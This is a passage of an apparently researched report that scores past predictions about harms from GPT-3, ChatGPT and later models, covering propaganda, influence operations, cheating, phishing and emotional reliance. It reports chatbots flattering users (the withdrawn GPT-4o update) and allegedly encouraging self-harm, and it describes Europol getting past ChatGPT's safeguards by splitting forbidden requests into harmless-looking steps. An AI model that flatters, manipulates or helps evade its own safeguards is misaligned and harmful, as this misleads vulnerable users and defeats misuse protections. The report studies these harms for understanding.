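| Invent material for a conspiracy theory | Easily imitated QAnon's style; effect on followers unknown |
| Target members of a religious or ethnic group | Credible messages within minutes, with a human editor |
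| Change people's minds | Some success, with a human selecting the messages |

For the last task, the researchers surveyed people about withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. The share of respondents who opposed the sanctions doubled after they read five short GPT-3 messages chosen by humans. According to IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, readers found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time. The survey asked about distant foreign policy questions, on which many people don't hold firm views.

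Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that CSET's researchers did not believe any existing system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election. They expected GPT-3 to help human operators write decent messages on a much larger scale. They thought China and Russia could deploy a similar system if they chose to, and called a future in which automated messages "cascade across the internet" plausible but not inevitable. They advised defenders to look for the fake accounts that spread propaganda, because the text itself is hard to spot.

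Others expected the quantity of synthetic text to matter most. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory worried that propagandists would use it in bulk "to stitch a blanket of pervasive lies", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the Risks of Language Model Deepfakes to Democracy*.

### Critics with other concerns

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that much of the danger existed even if nobody used the models for propaganda. It defined a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". People find meaning in fluent text anyway, because they are used to language coming from a person. If the training data overrepresents racist or sexist views, the model repeats them and readers may absorb them.

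They also objected to the environmental impact of large models. One example was an earlier estimate that training a single model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The estimate included an automated search for the best model design, which is not part of ordinary training. Their other concerns included datasets too large for anyone to document and research effort wasted on systems that only appear to understand language.

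OpenAI's own tests already supported the bias claim. Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 on 388 occupations and found that it was more likely to follow 83% of them with a male word than a female one. It also associated words such as "terrorism" with Islam more often than with other religions. Bender and colleagues based their warning about extremist recruitment on McGuffie and Newhouse's samples, so it should not count as an independent finding.

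The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought people were overrating GPT-3's abilities. For *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they tested it by having it finish short everyday stories. OpenAI had repeatedly put off their requests for access, so a colleague ran the tests. In one story, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, about a lawyer with stained trousers, GPT-3 had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but knew almost nothing about the world, so "you can never really trust what it says".

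Most of the examples in Marcus and Davis's article were failures. Their complete list, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), contains 157 tests, most of them the same prompts run at two settings. GPT-3 reasoned unreliably, passing 71 tests, failing 70, and giving flawed answers on the other 16.

Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and got four right answers. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never decline, so they reran the whole set. The newer version passed 40 of 80 tests (50%), compared with 45% in 2020, a difference small enough to be chance. Bizarre answers had become much rarer. GPT-3 now gave correct answers about proper attire for court and getting a table through a door.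 But it wrote that grape juice would spoil the taste of cranberry juice, and it failed a sum about frogs on a log that it had got right in 2020.

The 2022 results are too old to show how today's much stronger models would do. The prompts are also a poor test now, because they have been online for years with comments on the right answers, and a newer model may have learned them in training.

Even if Marcus and Davis were right about GPT-3's understanding, that was little reassurance about propaganda, because a propagandist may not mind the invented facts that make a model a bad adviser. CSET thought GPT-3's weaknesses, such as losing focus and drifting towards extreme views, mattered less in disinformation than elsewhere.

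### The misuse OpenAI found by March 2022

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers OpenAI's first nearly two years of running the interface. OpenAI had stopped "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. It had built its rules and monitoring around misleading political content and had paid less attention to some of the misuse it then encountered, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and users having GPT-3 act out racist fantasies.

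OpenAI also limited how much GPT-3 could write at once, because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can make misleading material look popular.

The account is valuable because OpenAI could see what its customers were doing. But OpenAI did not break down the "hundreds" by purpose or date, so we can't tell how many had tried to run influence operations. Restrictions on access probably partly explain why so few cases were seen. OpenAI had kept a waiting list until shortly before it published the account, and a propagandist who expected to fail the review may never have applied.

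Experts still had little evidence to work with. In October 2021, OpenAI helped organise a workshop at which 30 specialists discussed language models and influence operations. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which presented the organisers' conclusions, called the task of assessing the threat "inherently speculative".

### Influence operations since 2024

Evidence of real operations began to accumulate after ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 for reach, on a scale from 1 to 6.

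The campaigns it exposed in 2026 were more varied. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts, both probably from China. One wrote social media comments and made images blaming new data centers for higher household electricity bills. In August OpenAI banned accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. According to *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" favorable to Russia. The campaign was elaborate but seems to have reached "relatively small audiences".

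In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that an Iranian network had invented seven Western journalists and used their names on nearly 100 articles. The other operation was run by Russians, who controlled a research centre in Latin America through a made-up woman called Mia Clark. It mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it placed in Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

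The Russian operation reached further than any other in OpenAI's records, but it depended on human writers, and ChatGPT seems to have contributed little to its reach. It therefore does not seem to be the automated propaganda people feared in 2020. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, though they did use it for some fake leaked documents. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

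The operators of both October campaigns also boasted of getting false stories into news outlets. Those boasts need checking, because people who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate.

CSET had expected a government that wanted such a tool to deploy its own system. The Russians in the October case instead used a product from OpenAI, an American company, and hid their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. This difference may partly be due to the source of the evidence, since OpenAI's reports cover only the use of its own models.

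### Elections

Many countries voted in 2024, which made that year the first large test of warnings about AI and elections. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute counted 27 AI-made items that went viral around that year's British, French and European elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found that half involved no intent to deceive, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

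These counts contradict claims that AI content would swamp the 2024 elections. They are weaker evidence about machine-written text, which is what GPT-3 produces, because most of the cases involved images, audio or video. The counts may also miss some text, since fact-checkers are more likely to notice a fake video than a few thousand machine-written comments.

The US midterms of November 2026 involved far more AI content, much of it paid for openly by political groups. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level and found that about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some ads used AI in place of stock footage, while others showed candidates saying things they had never said. The spending total does not measure how many votes the ads changed, or whether the same ads would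 have worked less well if made with actors and a camera crew.

Chatbots also gave wrong voting information without anyone trying to deceive voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the web. Marcus and Davis, who complained that a fluent model could not be trusted, came closer to anticipating this problem than those who warned about propaganda.

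### How far AI text changes opinions

The best experiment on GPT-3 itself, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), appeared more than three years after the model. The researchers took six English-language articles from real covert campaigns, most of them linked to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write articles making the same points. They then asked Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. About 24% of those who had read nothing agreed, compared with about 47% of those who had read the real propaganda and about 44% of those who had read GPT-3's versions.

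GPT-3 did even better when a person improved the prompt or threw out the weakest articles, and under some conditions it matched the original propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues had registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Their findings strongly support CSET's view that a person working with GPT-3 could write effective propaganda. However, the participants had agreed to read the articles, whereas a real propagandist must first find readers. Human propagandists were also slightly better than unaided GPT-3, so its advantage would have been lower cost.

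Later experiments tested persuasion through conversation, which GPT-3's early critics had hardly considered. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people discuss an election with a chatbot that favoured one candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects were around 10 points in Canada and Poland. All of these shifts are larger than a campaign video usually produces.

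In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Most people who moved 3.9 points on the preference scale would still have voted as before, so the shift does not mean that 3.9% of votes changed. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and few voters would agree to do that with a propagandist's chatbot. These studies measure how well a model can persuade people once it has their attention. The influence operations of 2026 mostly struggled to get that attention, and difficulty producing text seldom held them back.

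### Scores

OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so undated claims are first scored as of June 2022. OpenAI restricted use of the model from the start and blocked hundreds of users, which may help explain why few influence operations came to light in those two years. The restrictions can't explain the record after June 2022, because by then propagandists could choose among many models, including open-weight ones with no monitoring.

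The paper's reassurance that misuse by less skilled people was "not immediate" cannot be judged right or wrong. Hundreds of attempts at misuse within 21 months count against it, but OpenAI did not report when the attempts began or how many caused harm.

| Claim | Who said it | Date | First score | Score today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can hardly tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones | Brown and colleagues | May 2020 | Borne out | Borne out | 52% correct judgments, where guessing gives 50% |
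| Misuse by less skilled people is not an immediate threat | Brown and colleagues | May 2020 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Hundreds of attempts by March 2022, without dates |
| Better models will eventually attract more malicious interest | Brown and colleagues | May 2020 | Borne out | Borne out | Hundreds of attempts on GPT-3; later threat reports |
| A paid interface makes it easier to respond to misuse | OpenAI | 2020 | Borne out | Borne out | OpenAI cut off hundreds of users and, later, whole networks |
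| GPT-3's account of everyday situations cannot be trusted | Marcus and Davis | August 2020 | Borne out | Borne out | It passed about half of their tests in both 2020 and 2022 |
| Unguarded copies of GPT-3 could radicalize people on a large scale | McGuffie and Newhouse | September 2020 | Not borne out so far | Not borne out so far | No good evidence of it, though private forums are hard to observe |
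| Large models repeat the biases in their training data | Bender and colleagues | March 2021 | Borne out | Borne out | OpenAI's own tests of GPT-3 |
| People working with GPT-3 can write persuasive propaganda | CSET | May 2021 | Borne out | Borne out | CSET's survey; Goldstein and colleagues' experiment |
| China and Russia could use such models in disinformation campaigns | CSET | May 2021 | Not borne out so far | Borne out late | Campaigns from both countries used ChatGPT |
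| Automated propaganda could cascade across the internet | CSET | May 2021 | Not borne out so far | Not borne out so far | Mostly small audiences; the widest-reaching case relied on human writers |
| Short posts may be a greater risk than long articles | OpenAI | March 2022 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Campaigns use both, and nobody has compared their effects |

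## ChatGPT in 2022: cheating, fraud and emotional reliance

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3. Companies that built products on GPT-3 had needed OpenAI's approval, but anyone could use ChatGPT by opening a website and typing a question. Solaiman and colleagues had warned about this kind of easy public interface in 2019.

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote much less about danger than it had when it announced GPT-2. Only one of the five limitations it listed concerned harmful requests. It admitted that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior" and that its content filter would make mistakes. It did not mention cheating, fraud or emotional dependence. It said that training on human feedback had brought "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gave no figures.

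OpenAI planned to learn about other problems from users. It was particularly interested in harm that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", when nobody is trying to make the chatbot misbehave. The most serious harm that people later attributed to ChatGPT was of this kind.

### Warnings in the first four months

Teachers and writers reacted first. On 6 December The Atlantic published Marche (2022), *Will ChatGPT Kill the Student Essay?*, which also ran under the headline "The College Essay Is Dead". Marche wrote that the tradition of teaching through essays was "about to be disrupted from the ground up" (quoted in O'Toole (2022), *Disagreement about AI and education*). Three days later Herman (2022), a high school teacher, was more cautious in *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English*. Herman noted that students had always had study guides but still had to do their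 own writing, and thought this "might be about to change". A contributor to Inside Higher Ed called such talk hyperbole.

School districts began restricting ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Los Angeles banned it in December, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January. New York's education department said ChatGPT could give quick answers but did not build critical thinking. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy.

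Security researchers meanwhile looked for criminals who were already using ChatGPT. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January, describes three cases from underground forums. One user shared a working program that collected files from a computer and sent them elsewhere. Another, who sold stolen databases but had little technical skill, posted an encryption tool that contained errors and said it was the first script he had ever written. A third posted code for part of an illegal online marketplace. Check Point identified no victims and called the tools "pretty basic". The company thought it was too early to judge how popular ChatGPT would become with criminals, but expected more sophisticated attackers to make better use of AI eventually. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023) that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and that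 it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, held workshops in which its specialists tried to misuse ChatGPT. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 27 March, concluded that criminals with only basic English could now write realistic phishing messages, without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away, and that people without technical knowledge could make simple malicious programs. The specialists could often get round the safeguards, for example by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. When they repeated their tests on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, all of the misuses still worked.

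Europol was unusually clear about what ChatGPT added to existing risks. It acknowledged that everything its specialists got from ChatGPT was already freely available online. ChatGPT would save criminals time, because it could give specific steps and answer follow-up questions. Europol did not estimate how many criminals would use it or how much they would steal.

Gary Marcus, who had tested GPT-3 in 2020, gave the broadest warnings. *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (Marcus, 2022) described systems such as ChatGPT as "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society", which is too vague to score. He worried mostly about misinformation, as many critics of GPT-3 had. But in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, he also suggested that scammers would use the models to create rings of fake websites and sell advertising on them. This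 was close to publishing low-grade text for money, which Jack Clark later called the most disruptive use of language models by 2024.

### BlackBerry's forecast of a cyberattack

Most of these warnings had no deadline, but respondents to a survey by BlackBerry, a former phone maker that by then sold security software, gave one. BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023) reports that 51% of them predicted that a successful cyberattack would be "credited to ChatGPT" in less than a year, and 78% expected one within two years. The press release, BlackBerry's *ChatGPT May Already Be Used In Nation State Cyberattacks* (2023), gives the one-year forecast in the same words.

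The respondents were 1,500 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in North America, Britain and Australia. The polling company OnePoll surveyed the 500 British respondents in January 2023, and 48% of them expected an attack within a year. People in these jobs know about cyberattacks but not necessarily about language models. BlackBerry also had an interest in the result, since it recommended AI-driven security products in the same article. The article's headline made the forecast sound like a consensus, though only about half of the respondents agreed with it.

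The forecast specifies more of the six parts of a claim than most. The harm is a successful cyberattack, the model is ChatGPT, the deadline is January 2024, and one attack is enough. It doesn't specify who must credit ChatGPT, or how much of the attack ChatGPT must be responsible for. On the plainest reading, someone who knows about a real attack must publicly name ChatGPT as one of the means.

By that standard, the forecast came true about a month before its deadline. In late December 2023 the South China Morning Post, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Chinese police had arrested four people over an attack on a company in Hangzhou using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The suspects had demanded 20,000 units of a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and had admitted to improving their program with ChatGPT's help.

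This was a small crime, and nobody showed that the four needed ChatGPT to commit it. If we read the forecast more strictly, as requiring that ChatGPT made the attack possible, its score in January 2024 would be "not borne out so far". The forecast was correct but not very informative. Thousands of criminals could try such an attack, and the forecast covered only the first case, not how common or damaging the attacks would be.

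In the same survey, 71% of respondents thought foreign states might already be using ChatGPT for malicious purposes. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI named five groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea that had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translation, fixing code and drafting phishing messages. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models it monitored.

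### Cheating before and after ChatGPT

Researchers at Stanford University and the school reform nonprofit Challenge Success had been asking American high school students about cheating for years, which let them compare answers from before and after ChatGPT. In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), Denise Pope, one of the researchers, said that 60% to 70% of students had long reported some form of cheating in the previous month. The share stayed about the same or fell slightly in 2023. Pope's colleague Victor Lee concluded that AI was "not increasing the frequency of cheating", though he thought this might change as students got used to it.

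*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) compared surveys from three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found cheating relatively stable. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after the release and also found that patterns of cheating had not changed.

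The surveys were anonymous and covered specific acts, such as copying material word for word, which makes honest answers more likely. But the 60% to 70% figure is the share of students who cheated at least once, so it can stay the same while students hand in much less of their own work. A student who used to copy one answer from a friend and now has ChatGPT write three essays counts the same in both years.

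A larger survey covers university students, but it has no comparison with earlier years. In spring 2024, Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues asked more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities about their use of AI. They published the results in Science in May 2026. About two-thirds of the students had used generative AI. At least 9% of those users had cheated with it, or about 6% of all students. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov told Kapoor that frequent use may lead to cheating, or that students inclined to cheat may use AI more.

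Chirikov considers the 9% figure conservative, because students had to recognise that they had broken the rules. He also said the survey felt like it was "from a past life already", because the tools and their use had grown so much since 2024. Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026) makes the same criticism.

Students themselves think AI cheating is common. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, found that about 59% thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. They were judging other people's behaviour, and rumours can inflate such estimates. Only 10% said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 45% had never used one for schoolwork.

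The evidence contradicts the idea that ChatGPT turned honest students into cheats in its first 18 months. It is weaker on how much students cheat now and on anything after 2024. The college essay has also survived, though Chirikov reports growing interest in moving to supervised assessment, such as handwritten or oral exams.

### Whether students learn less

Grades have barely changed. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) compared grades before and after spring 2023 and found that the average rose from 2.96 to 3.00 on a four-point scale, while the failure rate fell from 3.96% to 2.57%. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) separated the effects of ChatGPT and the pandemic by comparing courses where AI could do more of the work with courses where it could do less. It found no robust effect on grades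 and no significant change in failures. Students' earlier test scores still predicted their grades as accurately as before, which would be surprising if many weak students were getting top marks with ChatGPT.

However, grades are a poor measure of learning when a chatbot may have done the homework, and teachers may also have changed their assignments and exams in response. Comparing homework with exam results is more informative. *Argus* (2026) describes a program that scores students' homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2026, students whose homework scored higher tended to do worse on both midterm exams. The correlations were about -0.52, which means suspected AI use accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in midterm results. The correlation with the final exam was weaker, at -0.31.

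There was no such relationship in 2022 or early 2023, but few students' homework looked machine-written then, so there was little to correlate. The 2026 result also can't show whether students learned less because they used AI or turned to AI because they were already struggling.

Experiments can separate these explanations. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high school students to use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed to give hints, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody could use AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

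There are still few experiments of this quality. In March 2026 the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review, found 20 strong causal studies among more than 800 papers on AI in schools. By the end of June the collection had grown to 1,686 papers, and Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that 52 of them could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. New York's original objection that quick answers do not build thinking skills has held up fairly well, though the research gives less support to a ban on every use.

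In September 2026 the two largest school districts brought back restrictions. New York announced a moratorium on generative AI for its nearly 600,000 elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced one for all students. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, links the restrictions to concern about overreliance on technology in schools, a broader worry than the cheating that dominated the reaction in 2022. The new bans may be hard to enforce, because turning off generative AI across a whole district may be impossible, as Klein reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

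### Phishing experiments and fraud losses

Europol's claim that ChatGPT could write convincing phishing messages is easy to test, because companies already send fake phishing emails to train their staff. In 2023 IBM's security team sent about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company an email written either by ChatGPT or by IBM's specialists. About 11% clicked the link in ChatGPT's email, compared with 14% for the human one. The specialists took about 16 hours to research and write their email, while ChatGPT's took five minutes and five prompts.

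By the following year the gap had closed. Heiding, Lermen, Schneier and colleagues sent personalised emails to 101 volunteers for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). An AI system searched the web for information about each person, then wrote the message.

| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, as a control | 12% |
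| Human experts | 54% |
| AI without human help | 54% |
| AI with a human editor | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could differ from these by nearly 20 percentage points. The study can't show that AI and experts are exactly equal, but it does show that AI's emails were far more effective than ordinary spam. A click is only the first step in a fraud, since the victim must still hand over a password or money.

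Both experiments suggest that AI's main advantage for criminals is its low cost. Personalised phishing used to take a skilled person hours per target, so criminals reserved it for valuable victims. With AI, they can try it on many more people.

Official loss figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Americans reported $10.3 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024, an increase of $6.3 billion. But losses had risen by almost as much in the two years before ChatGPT, up $6.1 billion from $4.2 billion in 2020. Complaints about phishing fell from about 300,000 in 2022 to about 193,000 in 2024. Much of the money went to investment frauds, often involving cryptocurrency, which were already growing quickly before 2022.

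The FBI's totals cover what victims report, and victims rarely know whether a person or an AI wrote the messages that deceived them. Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not show how much AI added to losses. The totals also can't rule out a large effect, since losses might have levelled off after 2022 without AI. So we know that language models can write effective phishing messages and that criminals use them, but not how much extra money people have lost as a result.

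The warnings about novice hackers have stronger support, but it comes from later models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its model Claude to develop ransomware and sell it to other criminals, and that they seemed unable to build or repair the essential parts without Claude. Check Point also expected skilled attackers to go beyond basic tools, as they have in AI-run intrusions since 2025.

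### Emotional reliance

Check Point and Europol looked at how users might harm other people with ChatGPT. Hardly anyone asked at launch what might happen to users who came to depend on it for comfort or company.

Concern about emotional reliance on chatbots predates ChatGPT. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., DeepMind, 2021) warned that people might trust a conversational system too much because it seemed human. By September 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had published *Will AI make us crazy?*, which discussed existing concerns about young people, smartphones and social media. In August 2024 OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o had a separate heading for "emotional reliance" on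 the chatbot, which could now speak aloud.

By 2025, 12% of teenagers in a Pew survey had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition of attachment, and because such cases are rare, a small error in classifying conversations could change it considerably.

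Some people may find personal use of ChatGPT helpful, and it is not necessarily harmful. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. At the end, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

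### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A chatbot that agrees with everything can make reliance more dangerous, particularly for someone who is distressed or has lost touch with reality. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it can result from the way developers train chatbots. OpenAI's launch post explained that people ranked several answers to the same question and a second model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT to produce answers that this second model scored highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. OpenAI already knew that the raters' tastes affected the result, since it wrote that their preference for longer answers had helped make ChatGPT wordy.

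Three weeks after the launch, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence of the problem in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They had models answer questions, some of them political, from users who first described themselves. Larger models tended to give the answer that the description suggested the user would like, and training on human feedback did not remove this tendency. Few people connected the result with the emotional effects of a popular chatbot.

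On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and encouraged people who were angry or impulsive. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

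OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But a trial that measures whether users like a chatbot is a poor way to detect flattery, because users like flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. It also acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

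### Deaths and lawsuits

Marcus made the most specific forecast of harm to users, predicting in August 2022 that 2023 would bring the first death linked to a chatbot. Wired published the prediction that December. In spring 2023, news outlets reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. Some reports had blamed ChatGPT, but Marcus pointed out that the chatbot used GPT-J, an open-weight model from another group. He also wrote that the man was already vulnerable and that nobody could fully establish what had caused his death. Marcus expected more such cases, perhaps "hundreds or thousands".

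Marcus, in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, later counted at least eight wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI, and families have also sued Character.AI, the maker of another chatbot. The lawsuits allege that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves or failed to direct them to help. Filing a lawsuit does not prove that a chatbot caused a death. Chat records can show what the chatbot wrote, which is better evidence than is usually available about online influences, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

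The number of distressed users can't settle the question either. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many people have such thoughts without using a chatbot, so the figure mostly measures how often ChatGPT needs to respond well. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful conversations about self-harm comes closer to measuring bad responses, but it does not count injuries or deaths.

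### Scores

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so undated claims are first scored as of November 2024, two years later. OpenAI made no claim about emotional reliance at launch, so it gets no score on that topic.

| Claim | Who said it | Date | First score | Score today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT will sometimes follow harmful instructions | OpenAI | November 2022 | Borne out | Borne out | Europol's specialists got round its safeguards |
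| Human feedback has substantially reduced harmful outputs | OpenAI | November 2022 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | OpenAI gave no figures at launch |
| The college essay is dead | Headline of Marche's essay | December 2022 | Not borne out so far | Not borne out so far | Universities still set written work, though interest in supervised exams is growing |
| ChatGPT is a threat to the fabric of society | Marcus | December 2022 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Too vague |
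| Scammers could build rings of fake sites to sell advertising | Marcus | December 2022 | Borne out | Borne out | Clark's 2024 review of low-grade text published for money |
| The first chatbot-related death will come in 2023 | Marcus | December 2022 | Borne out (2023) | Borne out | Belgian case, with another model; cause uncertain |
| Larger models tend to tell users what they want to hear | Perez and colleagues | December 2022 | Borne out | Borne out | Their own tests; the GPT-4o update of 2025 |
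| Quick answers from ChatGPT do not build thinking skills | New York City schools | January 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Turkish experiment; Walker and colleagues' review |
| ChatGPT gives less skilled hackers new capabilities | Schneier | January 2023 | Cannot be scored | Borne out late | Ransomware seller who relied on Claude in 2025 |
| More sophisticated attackers will make better use of AI | Check Point | January 2023 | Not borne out so far | Borne out late | AI-run intrusions since 2025 |
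| A successful cyberattack will be credited to ChatGPT within a year | 51% of BlackBerry's respondents | January 2023 | Borne out (January 2024) | Borne out | Hangzhou ransomware case, if partial credit counts |
| Criminals with basic English can write realistic phishing messages | Europol | March 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | IBM's test; Heiding and colleagues' experiment |
| Language models let criminals commit fraud on a much larger scale | Europol | March 2023 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Loss figures do not isolate the effect of AI |
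| More chatbot-related deaths will follow | Marcus | April 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Later deaths and lawsuits; cause disputed |
| AI is not increasing how often students cheat | Lee | October 2023 | Borne out | Cannot be scored | High school surveys, which stop in 2024 |

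## GPT-4 in 2023: loss of control and the call for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom 10%. Earlier warnings had mostly been about what people would do with a language model. In the eleven weeks after GPT-4's release, well-known researchers also warned that people might lose control of such systems. Most of them were worried about GPT-4's successors, so their warnings could still be right even if GPT-4 itself turned out to be harmless.

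### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

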